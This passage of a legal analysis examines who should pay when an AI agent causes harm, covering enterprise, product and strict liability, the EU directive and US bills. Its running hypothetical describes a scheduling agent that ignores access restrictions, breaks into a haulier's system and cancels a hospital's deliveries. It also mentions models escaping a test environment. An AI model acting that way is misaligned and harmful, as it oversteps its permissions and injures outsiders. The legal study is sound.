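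The intrusion into the haulier's system is harder to classify because the answer depends on how the broker's activity is described. The broker could argue that hacking is not typical of freight broking and that finding delivery slots does not make it more likely. That is true of brokers who work by telephone, but this broker chose to pursue scarce slots with software that can act on other companies' systems and may try to get around restrictions. The intrusion looks characteristic of that activity, and the gym agent's behaviour supports this view. Under *Bazley*, a court may also consider whether the wrong furthered the employer's aims, as taking the haulier's slots did here.

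Suppose the agent, while searching for slots, publishes a false accusation of theft against a shopkeeper who has nothing to do with freight. If a human scheduler did this out of a private grudge, the broker would have a good defence, much like the employer of the arsonist guard. The broker has the same defence when the agent does it, because booking deliveries does not make false accusations more likely. But an agent has no private life that could explain its behaviour, so unless an outsider tampered with it, the behaviour probably came from the model or from how the integrator set it up. The accusation may be typical of supplying AI models, even though it is not typical of broking freight.

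Judges have found the test hard to apply consistently. The Canadian court that decided *Bazley* ruled by four votes to three on the same day, in *Jacobi v. Griffiths*, that a youth club was not liable for sexual assaults by its programme director. The law firm Emond Harnden reports that the majority found the connection between the club's group activities and the abuse too weak. York University's *Vicarious Liability* explains that the majority revived an older approach, which depends on whether the employee was still doing the job. The intrusion would probably satisfy both approaches, because the agent was still looking for slots, but the accusation would fail the older one.

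American states differ too. Keating (2024) cites California as one that takes the enterprise view of an employee's job, while others keep older tests. Even California's highest court has wavered, holding a city liable in 1991 for a rape by an on-duty police officer but refusing in 1995 to hold a hospital liable for a sexual assault by an ultrasound technician.

### A plan for driverless cars

Legislation could avoid much of this uncertainty by naming the activity and the company that must pay. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed such a law for cars in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019). American drivers cause the vast majority of crashes, and their insurers pay for them. Abraham and Rabin argue that this arrangement will make little sense once cars drive themselves, and that ordinary product liability will also become less suitable.

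Under the proposed "Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility" system, manufacturers would be responsible for all injuries arising out of the operation of highly automated vehicles, which never need a human to take over, at least in the conditions they are built for. An injured person would not have to prove negligence or a defect. The system would start once these vehicles made up about a quarter of all registered vehicles, a threshold that is still far off. Until then, existing law would apply.

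The scheme would follow the model of workers' compensation. Manufacturers would fund it through assessments, and its benefits would generally replace the right to sue. Exceptions would cover punitive damages, the responsibility of third parties and modifications by a vehicle's owner. A single national rule would apply.

A comparable scheme for AI agents would greatly help the patients in the running case. They would not have to work out why the agent cancelled the delivery, and their compensation would not depend on whether the broker could pay. A fund that every developer pays into could compensate them even if the responsible developer had gone out of business. The hospital might gain less, because the car plan covers injuries to people and most of the hospital's loss is spoiled medicine.

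Other features of the plan do not transfer easily to AI agents. A crash is visible, and a registered vehicle has an identifiable maker, but the haulier might see only that its bookings had disappeared, without knowing that an agent was responsible. Nobody keeps a register of AI agents from which to calculate shares. "Arising out of the operation" has a fairly clear meaning for a car, but for an agent it could cover a bad investment, a rude email or a wiped database. A workable scheme would probably have to begin with a narrow list of harms, such as bodily injury and physical damage.

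The owner of a driverless car also chooses little beyond the destination, whereas a business that deploys an agent chooses its task, and an integrator chooses which systems the agent can change. A fund that charged only developers would put no pressure on deployers or integrators to prevent harm. Abraham and Rabin recognise this problem in their exception for modified vehicles, but car owners rarely make such modifications, while integrators modify models as a regular part of their business.

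### Whose enterprise is it?

The most serious objection to enterprise liability is that several businesses profit from the same agent. The broker earns commissions, the contractor earns a fee, the integrator sells the agent and the developer sells access to the model. All four expose strangers to some risk. The principle that an enterprise should pay for its characteristic losses does not determine which of the four caused this loss.

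The flood in *Bushey* could also be tied to more than one party's activity. The repairs benefited the drydock's owner as well as the Coast Guard, and the owner was better placed to prevent the flood. Friendly could assign the harm to the Coast Guard because Lane plainly served in it. An AI agent that runs on one company's model and uses another's tools has no such clear tie to a single company.

Keating discusses a similar difficulty with products. A cut from a steak knife is a cost of using knives, because a knife must be sharp to be useful. An injury to a passenger is a cost of making cars if it happened because the manufacturer chose a soft, collapsible body, since a car does not need a weak body. An agent's ability to change things in other companies' systems is like the knife's sharpness, because the agent could not book anything without it. A tendency to ignore access restrictions is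 closer to the weak body. But customers also pay for persistence, and it is hard to say at what point persistence stops being useful.

Dividing the loss according to profit would fit Keating's idea of fairness, but it could leave the victims badly off. Suppose the broker earns nine times as much from the agent as the developer does, and the other two earn nothing. The broker would owe $9 million of the $10 million loss but pay only $1 million. The developer would pay its $1 million share, so the victims would collect $2 million. Companies could also shift their profits by changing what they charge one another.

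A legislature could instead make one company liable for everything, as nuclear law does with the operator of a power plant. Victims would know whom to sue. Under Traynor's reasoning, the liable company would probably be the integrator, which resembles the bottler in *Escola*. Another company had made the glass, but the bottler put the finished product on the market, and Traynor would have held a manufacturer liable even for a hidden defect in a supplier's component. But the integrator can pay only half of the loss. Making the developer liable would get victims paid in full, but the other three companies would have less reason to be careful unless the developer could recover money from them or charge more for risky uses.

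The law could also treat the whole chain as one enterprise and let victims collect from any member. In *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), a case about a gasoline truck, a concurring judge wrote that if a manufacturing defect had let the fuel escape, the truck's owner was best placed to pursue the manufacturer. Keating generalizes from this that companies that deal with one another know better than a court which of them can reduce a particular risk, so the law can leave them to allocate the risk by contract. As with indemnities, this works less well if one company dictates the terms or nobody negotiates.

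Treating the chain as one enterprise also goes too far in simple cases. The developer would have to pay for the warehouse roof, although the broker could have made the same booking mistake with any other model or with a clerk. The developer would in effect be forced to insure the freight business and every other business that used its model.

Assigning different risks to different companies avoids that result. The developer would be liable for risks that come with the model whoever uses it, and the deployer for risks that come with the job. To tell them apart, a court could ask whether the same harm might have happened with a different model or a different deployer. Another model would also sometimes have booked the wrong bay for the broker, so the roof is the broker's responsibility. The same model might also have published a false accusation if a hotel had used it, so that risk is the developer's,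 unless the integrator's changes caused it.

The intrusion comes from both sources. A model that ignores access restrictions could do so for any customer. But this one would not have entered the haulier's system if the broker had not wanted slots, and it could act there only with tools the integrator had supplied. For mixed risks like this, victims need joint and several liability, because the broker could not pay a large share.

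The companies could argue about their shares after paying. The best evidence would be a comparison across customers. If agents built on the same model had entered strangers' systems while working for gyms, hotels and freight brokers, the risk would clearly come from the model. A developer that hosts its model could make this comparison more easily than anyone else, so courts would have to require it to disclose the records. These disputes could be as expensive as those about negligence, but the hospital and the patients would not have to wait for the outcome.

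This division of risks fits the theory better than the other possible replies, because each company pays for the risk its own activity adds. But a small company may still be unable to pay. If the warehouse roof costs $3 million to repair, the broker owes all of it but can pay only $1 million. The developer owes nothing because it did nothing to create that risk, so the warehouse's owner loses $2 million unless the broker is insured.

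## When does a harmful agent count as a defective product?

Under product liability, victims have to prove that the product was defective, but in principle they do not have to show that the producer was careless. In the running case, the broker and the contractor only used the scheduling agent, so the claim would be against the integrator and the developer, which made it.

### Three kinds of defect

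American courts usually distinguish three kinds of defect. A product has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from its intended design, as a bottle with a hidden crack does, and the producer is liable even if it took all possible care. A product has a *design defect* if the design itself is unreasonably dangerous, which affects every unit. A product has a *warning defect* if it lacks reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

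Manufacturing defects are rare in software because every copy is the same. If a model ignores access restrictions, a court would probably treat that as a design problem. The hospital's lawyers could argue that the model departs from what its developer intended, but there is no correctly made version to compare it with.

A claim based on a missing warning is not promising either. The hospital did not know the agent existed, so no warning could have protected it directly. The developer could have warned the integrator that the model sometimes works around restrictions, and the integrator might then have granted narrower permissions. The victims would have to prove that the integrator would have done so, although Ramakrishnan notes that courts often help with a "heeding presumption", which assumes that people follow adequate warnings.

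American states use two main tests for design defects. Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the *risk-utility test*, a court weighs the risks of the design against its benefits, and many states require the victim to identify a *reasonable alternative design* that would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost.

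The risk-utility test is hard to tell apart from negligence. An agent that asks a human to approve every cancellation is an alternative design, and a court would assess that design much as it would when deciding whether the integrator was careless. To succeed against the developer, the victims would need to identify a way of training the model that would have prevented the intrusion without making the model much less useful. If nobody had found one, the claim would probably fail, as it would in negligence. California law is more favorable to victims because, under the jury instruction Ramakrishnan quotes, once they show that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the producer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

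The consumer-expectation test suits the hospital better, since few people would expect a scheduling agent to cancel a stranger's deliveries. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court reserved the test for cases in which everyday experience is enough to judge a product's safety. This failure is easy to understand, even though the model is extremely complicated. The victims' lack of a contract would not matter. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the same court let bystanders sue over a defective car, partly because they have no chance to inspect it. The developer also could not argue that the agent acted autonomously, because California's AB 316 rules out that defence.

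### Software and *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Product liability law covers an AI agent only if the agent is a product. American law traditionally defined products as tangible goods and excluded services and ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopaedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product, but suggested that software might be one.

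Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 Missouri appeals court ruling that Lyft's ride-hailing app was one. In 2023 a California state judge ruled that social media platforms were not products, but allowed negligence claims against them to proceed. The same year, a federal judge in California considered the platforms' features one by one and reached a result more favourable to claimants.

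*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) was the first major ruling on a chatbot built on a large language model. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. A federal trial court in Florida held that the app was a product for her claims about its design, such as its alleged failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The court also allowed a claim to proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component, which matters for any developer whose model is used in another company's agent.

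The court was deciding only whether the case could go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the app was defective or that it caused the boy's death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and no appeal court reviewed the decision. The court's distinction between design and ideas should be easier to apply to agents than to chatbots, because the hospital's complaint is about what the agent did in a booking system, not about anything it said.

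### Who is liable under the EU's new directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product. Its preamble, set out in the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), explains that this includes AI systems and applies whether the software runs on a customer's device or in the cloud.

The directive replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026 (a correction in May moved the date from December 9). The old law still applies to older products. But if an update or an AI system's continued learning substantially changes a product, the new version counts as entering the market then. A model released in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules through a major update after that date.

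The manufacturer of a defective product is liable, and so is the manufacturer of a defective component that made it defective. A company that puts its own name on someone else's product counts as a manufacturer, as does one that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it or puts it to use. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. Distributors are liable only if they fail to name a responsible company within a month of a victim's request.

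In the running case, the integrator is the manufacturer of the agent and the developer is the manufacturer of a component, the model. The patients could recover damages from the developer only if they showed that the model itself was defective. The developer could avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the integrator's design, for example if the integrator had set the agent to proceed without asking. The broker and the contractor would owe nothing under the directive merely for using or supervising the agent.

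If both producers are liable, the patients can collect their full loss from either one. The contractor's inattention would not reduce what the producers owe, and no contract can limit their liability to the patients.

### Defects, updates and evidence

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer-expectation test, and victims do not have to propose an alternative design. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product, how other products may affect it, and its ability to keep learning. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. Warnings do not make an unsafe product safe, and releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

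A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. The manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates. A developer that hosts its model would therefore find it very hard to argue that dangerous behaviour developed after the model left its control.

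Manufacturers also have a *development-risk defence* for defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, including knowledge gained while the product was still under their control. This matters for AI because the defence does not cover defects that could be discovered but not cured. Suppose the developer's tests show that its model sometimes works around access restrictions, and no known training method removes the tendency. A court might find that the developer was not negligent, but the developer could not use this defence under the directive. The patients would still have to show that the model was less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

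The rules on evidence help victims most. Once claimants have made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence in a form the claimants can understand, which may require the defendant to compile new documents. The court must keep disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets. The patients could ask for the developer's test results and the integrator's record of the agent's permissions. But the contractor, which holds the activity logs, is not a defendant under the directive, so national procedure would determine whether the patients could see the logs.

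Courts must presume that a product is defective in any of these situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it was required to produce;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, such as a duty to keep logs;
- the harm resulted from an obvious malfunction.

The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle, which is what injured Gladys Escola. The patients would argue that an agent that breaks into a stranger's booking system has malfunctioned just as obviously. The integrator might answer that the agent was obtaining slots, as intended.

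If the patients prove a defect, and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes causation. If technical complexity makes the defect or its link to their injuries excessively difficult to prove, the patients need to show only that it is likely, and they do not have to explain how the model works. The defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have given victims similar help with fault-based claims. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were still divided over reviving such rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

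### Patients can claim, businesses cannot

Only natural persons can claim under the directive. It covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property, unless the victim used the property exclusively for professional purposes. It also covers the destruction of data, unless the data is used even partly for professional purposes. Pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not by themselves grounds for a claim.

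The patients could therefore recover their medical costs and lost income, and compensation for pain and suffering where national law allows it. An insurer that had paid for their treatment could take over that part of the claim. The hospital would get nothing for its medicines, because it is not a natural person and held them for professional use. If the medicines made up $4 million of the $10 million, the hospital could not recover that $4 million under the directive, even though the developer could afford to pay it. The directive also would not cover the haulier's lost income or the bookings that PocketOS's rental firms thought they had lost. These businesses would have to rely on a contract or on national tort law, without the directive's help on evidence.

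The directive also does not cover customers who lose money without injury or damage to property. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent, and the directive would not change that.

The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for defects in the software. Charging for software makes supplying it commercial, as does collecting users' personal data for most purposes. It is less clear how courts will treat a company that gives away a model's weights to attract business to its other products. If the developer in the running case qualified for the exemption, the patients could claim only from the integrator, which can pay at most $5 million.

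### How far member states have got

Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and many seem likely to miss the deadline. In the summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other states had draft laws, and seven had taken early steps. The law firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

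According to Wolf Theiss' newer *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), Slovakia had also put the directive into national law, but Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland, Romania and Slovenia had not. Bulgaria's government had not sent its draft to parliament by November 27. In Germany, the Bundestag scheduled its vote for October 8 (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026) and passed the law that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the German rules will cover apps, software and AI systems from December 9.

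Victims could lose money if their country is late in adopting the directive, because they normally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company until it is part of national law. They may, however, have a claim against the state for the delay.

The national laws will also differ slightly. Finland will keep its long-standing ban on the development-risk defence, while Germany will keep the defence for most products. Finland and Sweden have also drafted an easier test for when proof is too difficult. Reed Smith doubts that the directive allows this, since it generally bars countries from giving victims more or less protection than it provides.

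### The AI LEAD Act

The United States has no comparable national statute. The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025, would create one. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The bill would give victims four claims against the developer of an AI system:

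- **Careless design:** the developer failed to take reasonable care over the design, and this caused the harm.
- **Careless warnings:** it failed to take reasonable care to provide adequate instructions or warnings.
- **Broken promise:** the system did not live up to an express statement that the developer had made about it.
- **Defective condition:** the system was unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

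Only the claim for a defective condition is fully strict, since it applies even to a developer that took all possible care. The bill does not specify how courts should identify a defective condition. For careless design, it requires proof of a reasonable alternative design unless the design is "manifestly unreasonable". If courts applied that requirement to the strict claim too, victims would gain little from that claim. The bill would also let courts infer a defect when an accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause.

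Under the bill, "developer" includes anyone who designs, codes or substantially modifies an AI system, so the integrator would almost certainly be one. The broker and the contractor would be *deployers*, because the bill uses that word for anyone who uses or operates a system. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. It could also be held liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the claim against the deployer if a developer able to pay was in the case.

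In the running case, the broker and the contractor would therefore drop out of a lawsuit under the Act. The victims would lose little, because the two firms have only $1.5 million between them. But even if the contractor had ignored warnings about the agent, the victims would need a separate negligence claim to hold it responsible. The stand-in rule would help little if the developer were insolvent, since the broker could pay only $1 million. The drafting is confusing where developer and deployer are both at fault, because each would be "jointly and severally liable" but only for the portion of the harm that its own conduct caused, which sounds more like several liability.

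The bill would also bar developers from using their contracts with deployers to waive rights, dictate where or how a dispute is heard, or unreasonably limit their liability. The same ban would apply to the terms that developers and deployers impose on users. This would help customers such as PocketOS but not the hospital, which accepted no terms.

The bill counts financial injury as harm, which neither the EU directive nor ordinary American product liability does when there is no other damage. This could help the haulier, but only if businesses can sue under the bill, which a court would have to decide. The bill defines a claimant to include companies, but the section that creates the right to sue mentions only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general.

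| Loss in the running case | American product liability | EU directive | AI LEAD Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' injuries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital's spoiled medicines | Usually | No | Unclear whether a business can sue |
| Haulier's lost income | Usually not | No | Unclear whether a business can sue |

Even a "yes" means only that the law recognises the type of loss. The victims would still have to prove a defect.

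### Is the developer the right target?

The main economic argument for product liability is that producers can often prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else. Guido Calabresi called such a party the *cheapest cost avoider*. If a model tends to work around access restrictions, its developer can correct the tendency once for all customers. Otherwise each integrator has to build its own safeguard, and each deployer has to watch for failures it may not understand. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University and probably the best-known defender of product liability for AI, argues that it can cover many of developers' choices, including how they clean training data and test their models.

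The developer is not always the cheapest cost avoider, however. The integrator could have withheld the agent's power to cancel bookings, which would probably have cost less than retraining the model. Product liability can account for this because a court can find the agent defective without finding the model defective. But product liability does not cover a contractor that could have prevented the harm by reading its alerts.

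Ramakrishnan thinks the case for treating AI models as products is weaker than many scholars suppose. He points out that American product liability applies only to products that a business has sold or distributed, and a developer that uses a model only internally has done neither. In one of his examples, a developer uses an unreleased model to sell its other products on message boards. The model encourages a man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother. The brother could sue for negligence but not under product liability. The intrusion at Hugging Face raises the same problem, because OpenAI's models got out during an internal test.

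The EU directive partly closes this gap. A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, and the directive applies once the company first uses the product commercially in the EU. The brother might therefore have a claim under the directive, but Hugging Face would not, because it is a company.

Openly released models raise a similar problem. Ramakrishnan accepts that giving away a model for commercial advantage may count as distribution, but a release with no commercial motive almost certainly does not. Courts could broaden the definition to cover such releases, but everyone in a product's chain of distribution is normally liable for its defects, so a hobbyist who put the free model into a small app could owe as much as the company that trained it.

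He also worries that the doctrine would focus jurors on the wrong facts. They would have to compare the model's design with an alternative, although developers discover a model's behaviour through training more than they design it. The real complaint may be that the developer tested too little, or that its staff failed to notice a customer misusing the model, in which case there may be nothing wrong with the model. The AI LEAD Act addresses part of this objection by defining design to include training, testing and even "unexpected skills or behaviors", but it does not cover careless monitoring by staff.

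Ramakrishnan also objects to the doctrine's special focus on consumers. In the running case, that focus could mislead a court. The scheduling agent's consumer is the broker, which wants slots and may be pleased with a persistent agent. A jury that considered only the broker's expectations might think the agent worked well. The hospital needs the jury to consider what outsiders are entitled to expect, as the EU directive does by referring to the public at large.

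Ramakrishnan's objections show that product liability cannot replace negligence, but they are no reason to deny the patients a product claim where the law offers one, and he does not say they are. He would instead add product liability's most useful feature, the inference from an obvious malfunction, to negligence law. If a model did something closely comparable to a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly fell short of the safety people can legitimately expect, a jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. The hospital could then take its case to a jury based on the intrusion alone, whether the developer had sold the model, given it away or kept it for its own use.

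## Should anyone be liable without either fault or defect?

If all four parties in the running case were careful, and neither the model nor the agent was defective, the hospital and the patients can recover damages only under a rule that makes a company pay simply because its activity caused the harm. English and American courts apply such rules to a few hazards, including explosives and wild animals. Some lawyers and campaigners want them to cover the most capable AI models too.

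### Reservoirs and explosives

The rule on hazards that escape comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). A Lancashire mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water burst through disused mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal workings. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable even though he had not known about the shafts. It reasoned that anyone who brings onto their land something likely to do damage if it escapes keeps it there at their own risk, at least if this is not a natural use of the land.

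The rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* would give the victims little help in England, though the comparison is tempting now that OpenAI's models have got out of a test environment. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords confined the rule to exceptionally dangerous and unusual uses of land, and to claimants with an interest in the affected land. It also ruled out compensation for personal injury, so the patients could not rely on the rule.

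American courts developed a broader rule for *abnormally dangerous activities*, and blasting is the standard example. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), a summary of case law like the one on agency, lists six factors for a court to weigh:

- whether the activity creates a high degree of risk to people, land or goods;
- whether any harm is likely to be great;
- whether reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk;
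- whether the activity is uncommon;
- whether it is unsuitable for the place where it happens;
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The *Restatement (Third)* (2010) reduces these to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The activity's value is no longer a separate factor.

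Many strict liability claims fail because more care would have prevented the accident. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a tank car in a railway yard near Chicago, and the railway that ran the yard sued the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical. Judge Richard Posner refused to impose strict liability. Tank cars do not leak if people maintain and inspect them properly, so he thought negligence law could deal with the problem.

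The harm must also be of the kind that makes the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened a farmer's mother mink, which then killed their young. The farmer lost. Courts impose strict liability for blasting because it throws debris and shakes buildings, not because it frightens animals.

### Training, release and office work

Applying the six factors leads to different answers for training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), releasing it, and deploying an ordinary office agent.

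| Factor | Training a frontier model | Releasing it | Deploying an office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| High degree of risk | Disputed | Disputed, but greater than in training | Low |
| Great harm | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |
| Care cannot eliminate the risk | Partly true | Mostly true for open weights | Mostly false |
| Uncommon activity | Yes | Few companies do it, but many people use the result | No |
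| Unsuitable place | Hardly relevant | Hardly relevant | Hardly relevant |
| Danger outweighs value | Disputed | Disputed | No |

Training consists of calculations in a data centre, but the Hugging Face intrusion suggests that it may not be harmless, because the intrusion happened during an internal test and not through a public product. However, the intrusion's known costs were financial, and both Restatements are concerned with physical harm. A claimant would need evidence that a model in training or testing could injure people, and that careful containment would not reliably prevent this. Developers' own tests for dangerous capabilities would be the obvious place to look for that evidence.

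Once a model is released, the danger depends much more on what other people do. Courts have generally refused to treat selling handguns as abnormally dangerous. In *Martin v. Harrington & Richardson* (1984), a federal appeals court reasoned that the danger of a gun comes from its use, not its sale. A developer that publishes its model's weights could make the same argument. The argument is less convincing for a developer that hosts its model, because that developer still runs the model whenever a customer's agent acts.

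The Third Restatement's requirement that the risk remain even when everyone takes care also favours developers. If the integrator could have kept the agent out of the haulier's system by granting it narrower permissions, a court could treat the developer like the chemical manufacturer in *Indiana Harbor Belt*.

Common usage is a further problem for strict liability. The Third Restatement treats supplying electricity as common because the wires reach most homes, even though a single company may provide it. Supplying frontier models may come to be treated as common too. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines deploying AI agents and tools. The more widely businesses use a model, the weaker the argument that supplying it is unusual, even if its dangers are growing.

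The office agent fails almost every part of the test. Most scheduling errors cause no physical injury, and spending limits, narrow permissions and human approval prevent many of the serious ones. So the broker and the contractor would almost certainly not be strictly liable.

A court could plausibly hold that training and hosting a frontier model is abnormally dangerous, but, as in the mink case, the hospital would still have to show that its harm is the kind that makes the activity dangerous. Spoiled medicine would not qualify if the danger is that a model could help somebody build a biological weapon. The hospital has a much better claim if the danger is that capable models do things nobody authorised, because the intrusion is a small example of that.

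### Who keeps the animal?

AI agents, like animals, act by themselves and cannot pay damages. The law makes the keeper of a wild animal strictly liable for the harm it does as a wild animal, however tame it seems. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a trained elephant, which knocked over a booth and injured a performer inside. The judge accepted that this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but the circus still had to pay because elephants are a dangerous species.

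For a dog or another domestic animal, the traditional rule makes the keeper strictly liable only if the keeper knew, or had reason to know, that this animal was unusually dangerous. (Many American states have stricter statutes for dog bites.)

If courts classed frontier models with elephants, safety training would be no defence, just as the circus's training was not. But liability would fall on the keeper, who is whoever owns or possesses the animal, and a breeder who has sold a tiger no longer keeps it. The most obvious keepers of the scheduling agent are the broker that uses it and the contractor that supervises it. Together they can pay $1.5 million, which leaves $8.5 million of the victims' loss unpaid.

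An ordinary office agent is more like a dog, and the analogy works even less well for it. The developer may know from its tests that the model tends to work around access restrictions, but it may have handed the model over. The broker has the agent but probably knows nothing of this tendency. Neither then has both the possession and the knowledge the rule requires. A developer that hosts its model might have both, since the model stays on its machines and the developer can watch for misbehaviour across all its customers.

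An old rule on straying livestock also makes a farmer strictly liable if cattle wander onto a neighbour's land and damage it. This is the closest match to an agent that enters a haulier's booking system without anyone intending it, but the rule protects land, whereas the haulier lost bookings.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Law professor Gabriel Weil makes a detailed case for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He observes that a developer collects the profits of a more capable model but bears only part of the risk. Negligence law does not correct this, because the best precaution may have been to delay training or release until the developer understood the model better, and courts rarely second-guess such decisions.

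Weil would therefore treat training and deploying advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous activities. Either courts or legislatures could make this change.

A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) makes a similar economic argument and calls for strict liability at least where harm results from building systems with "unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable behavior". Strict liability on those terms would probably cover the intrusion into the haulier's system but not the damaged warehouse roof.

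Strict liability still fails if the harm is too large for anyone to pay, and after the worst disasters there might be no working court to sue in. Weil proposes *punitive damages*, which a court awards on top of compensation. He would add them in smaller cases where the developer can still pay, if the accident came from the same kind of failure that could cause a catastrophe.

In an invented example, a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, and its developer could pay at most $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $10 million of it, so the other $990 million has no effect on its decisions. If the same weakness will probably cause 20 smaller accidents, a court could cover this gap by adding $49.5 million to the damages for each. If the running case were one of the 20, the developer would owe $59.5 million in total.

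The additional sum should be largest for accidents that most resemble the feared catastrophe, to give the developer a reason to fix the weakness behind both. An agent that breaks into a stranger's system raises more concern about loss of control than one that misreads a height limit.

Weil's proposal conflicts with existing law. Most American states allow punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or similarly serious misconduct, a requirement that Weil would drop. The US Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. The award in the example is about five times the compensation, but if five accidents were expected instead of 20, it would be $198 million, or nearly 20 times. And in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that juries may not punish a defendant for harm to people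 outside the lawsuit, whereas Weil's awards reflect a risk to the whole population.

The estimates are the weakest part of the plan. Nobody can say with confidence whether a model's chance of causing a catastrophe is one in 10,000 or one in a million, and the award in the example would be 100 times larger at the first figure than at the second. But leaving the risk out amounts to estimating the chance at zero. A harder problem is that the plan works only if smaller accidents come first. If a model's first serious failure is the catastrophe, no court will have made the developer pay for the risk beforehand.

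Punitive damages also do not compensate the victims of the catastrophe itself, because the money goes to people hurt in smaller accidents, who have already received full compensation.

### Trahan's CLAIM Act

Targeted News Service reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026. The draft would make developers responsible for harm their agents cause, and Stanciuc reports that taking reasonable care would not excuse them. The Hawley–Murphy bill, by contrast, would hold developers liable only if they lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking.

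The draft would mainly benefit outsiders. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes it as making it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* also identifies developers as the target. In the running case, the hospital and the patients would no longer need to know what the developer tested or how the agent reached its decision.

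How much the victims collected would depend on the definitions in the final law. The integrator built the scheduling agent on the developer's model. The victims could collect all $10 million if the developer counts as responsible for the agent because it trained the model, but $5 million if only the integrator does. A definition of harm limited to bodily injury would exclude the hospital's medicines, while one that included financial loss could help the haulier. The law would also affect deployers, because it would have to allow or forbid a developer that has paid to recover money from a careless broker or contractor.

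Strict liability for developers does not always protect outsiders. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) describes a state bill, A5607, that would require chatbot providers to ensure that their products do not injure "a user". Providers could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. The bill was before an Assembly committee in mid-November. Even if the scheduling agent counted as a chatbot, its user would be the broker or the contractor, so the duty would not protect the hospital.

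### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a text for state legislatures to adopt. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models to be abnormally dangerous, so judges would not have to weigh the Restatement factors. But its strict liability covers only *catastrophic harm*, which means any of the following:

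- the death of 100 or more people;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of something else vital to the state's security, economy, public health or safety;
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

Deaths and injuries count if they happen in a single event, or if one developer's models cause them within any 12-month period. Property damage also adds up over 12 months.

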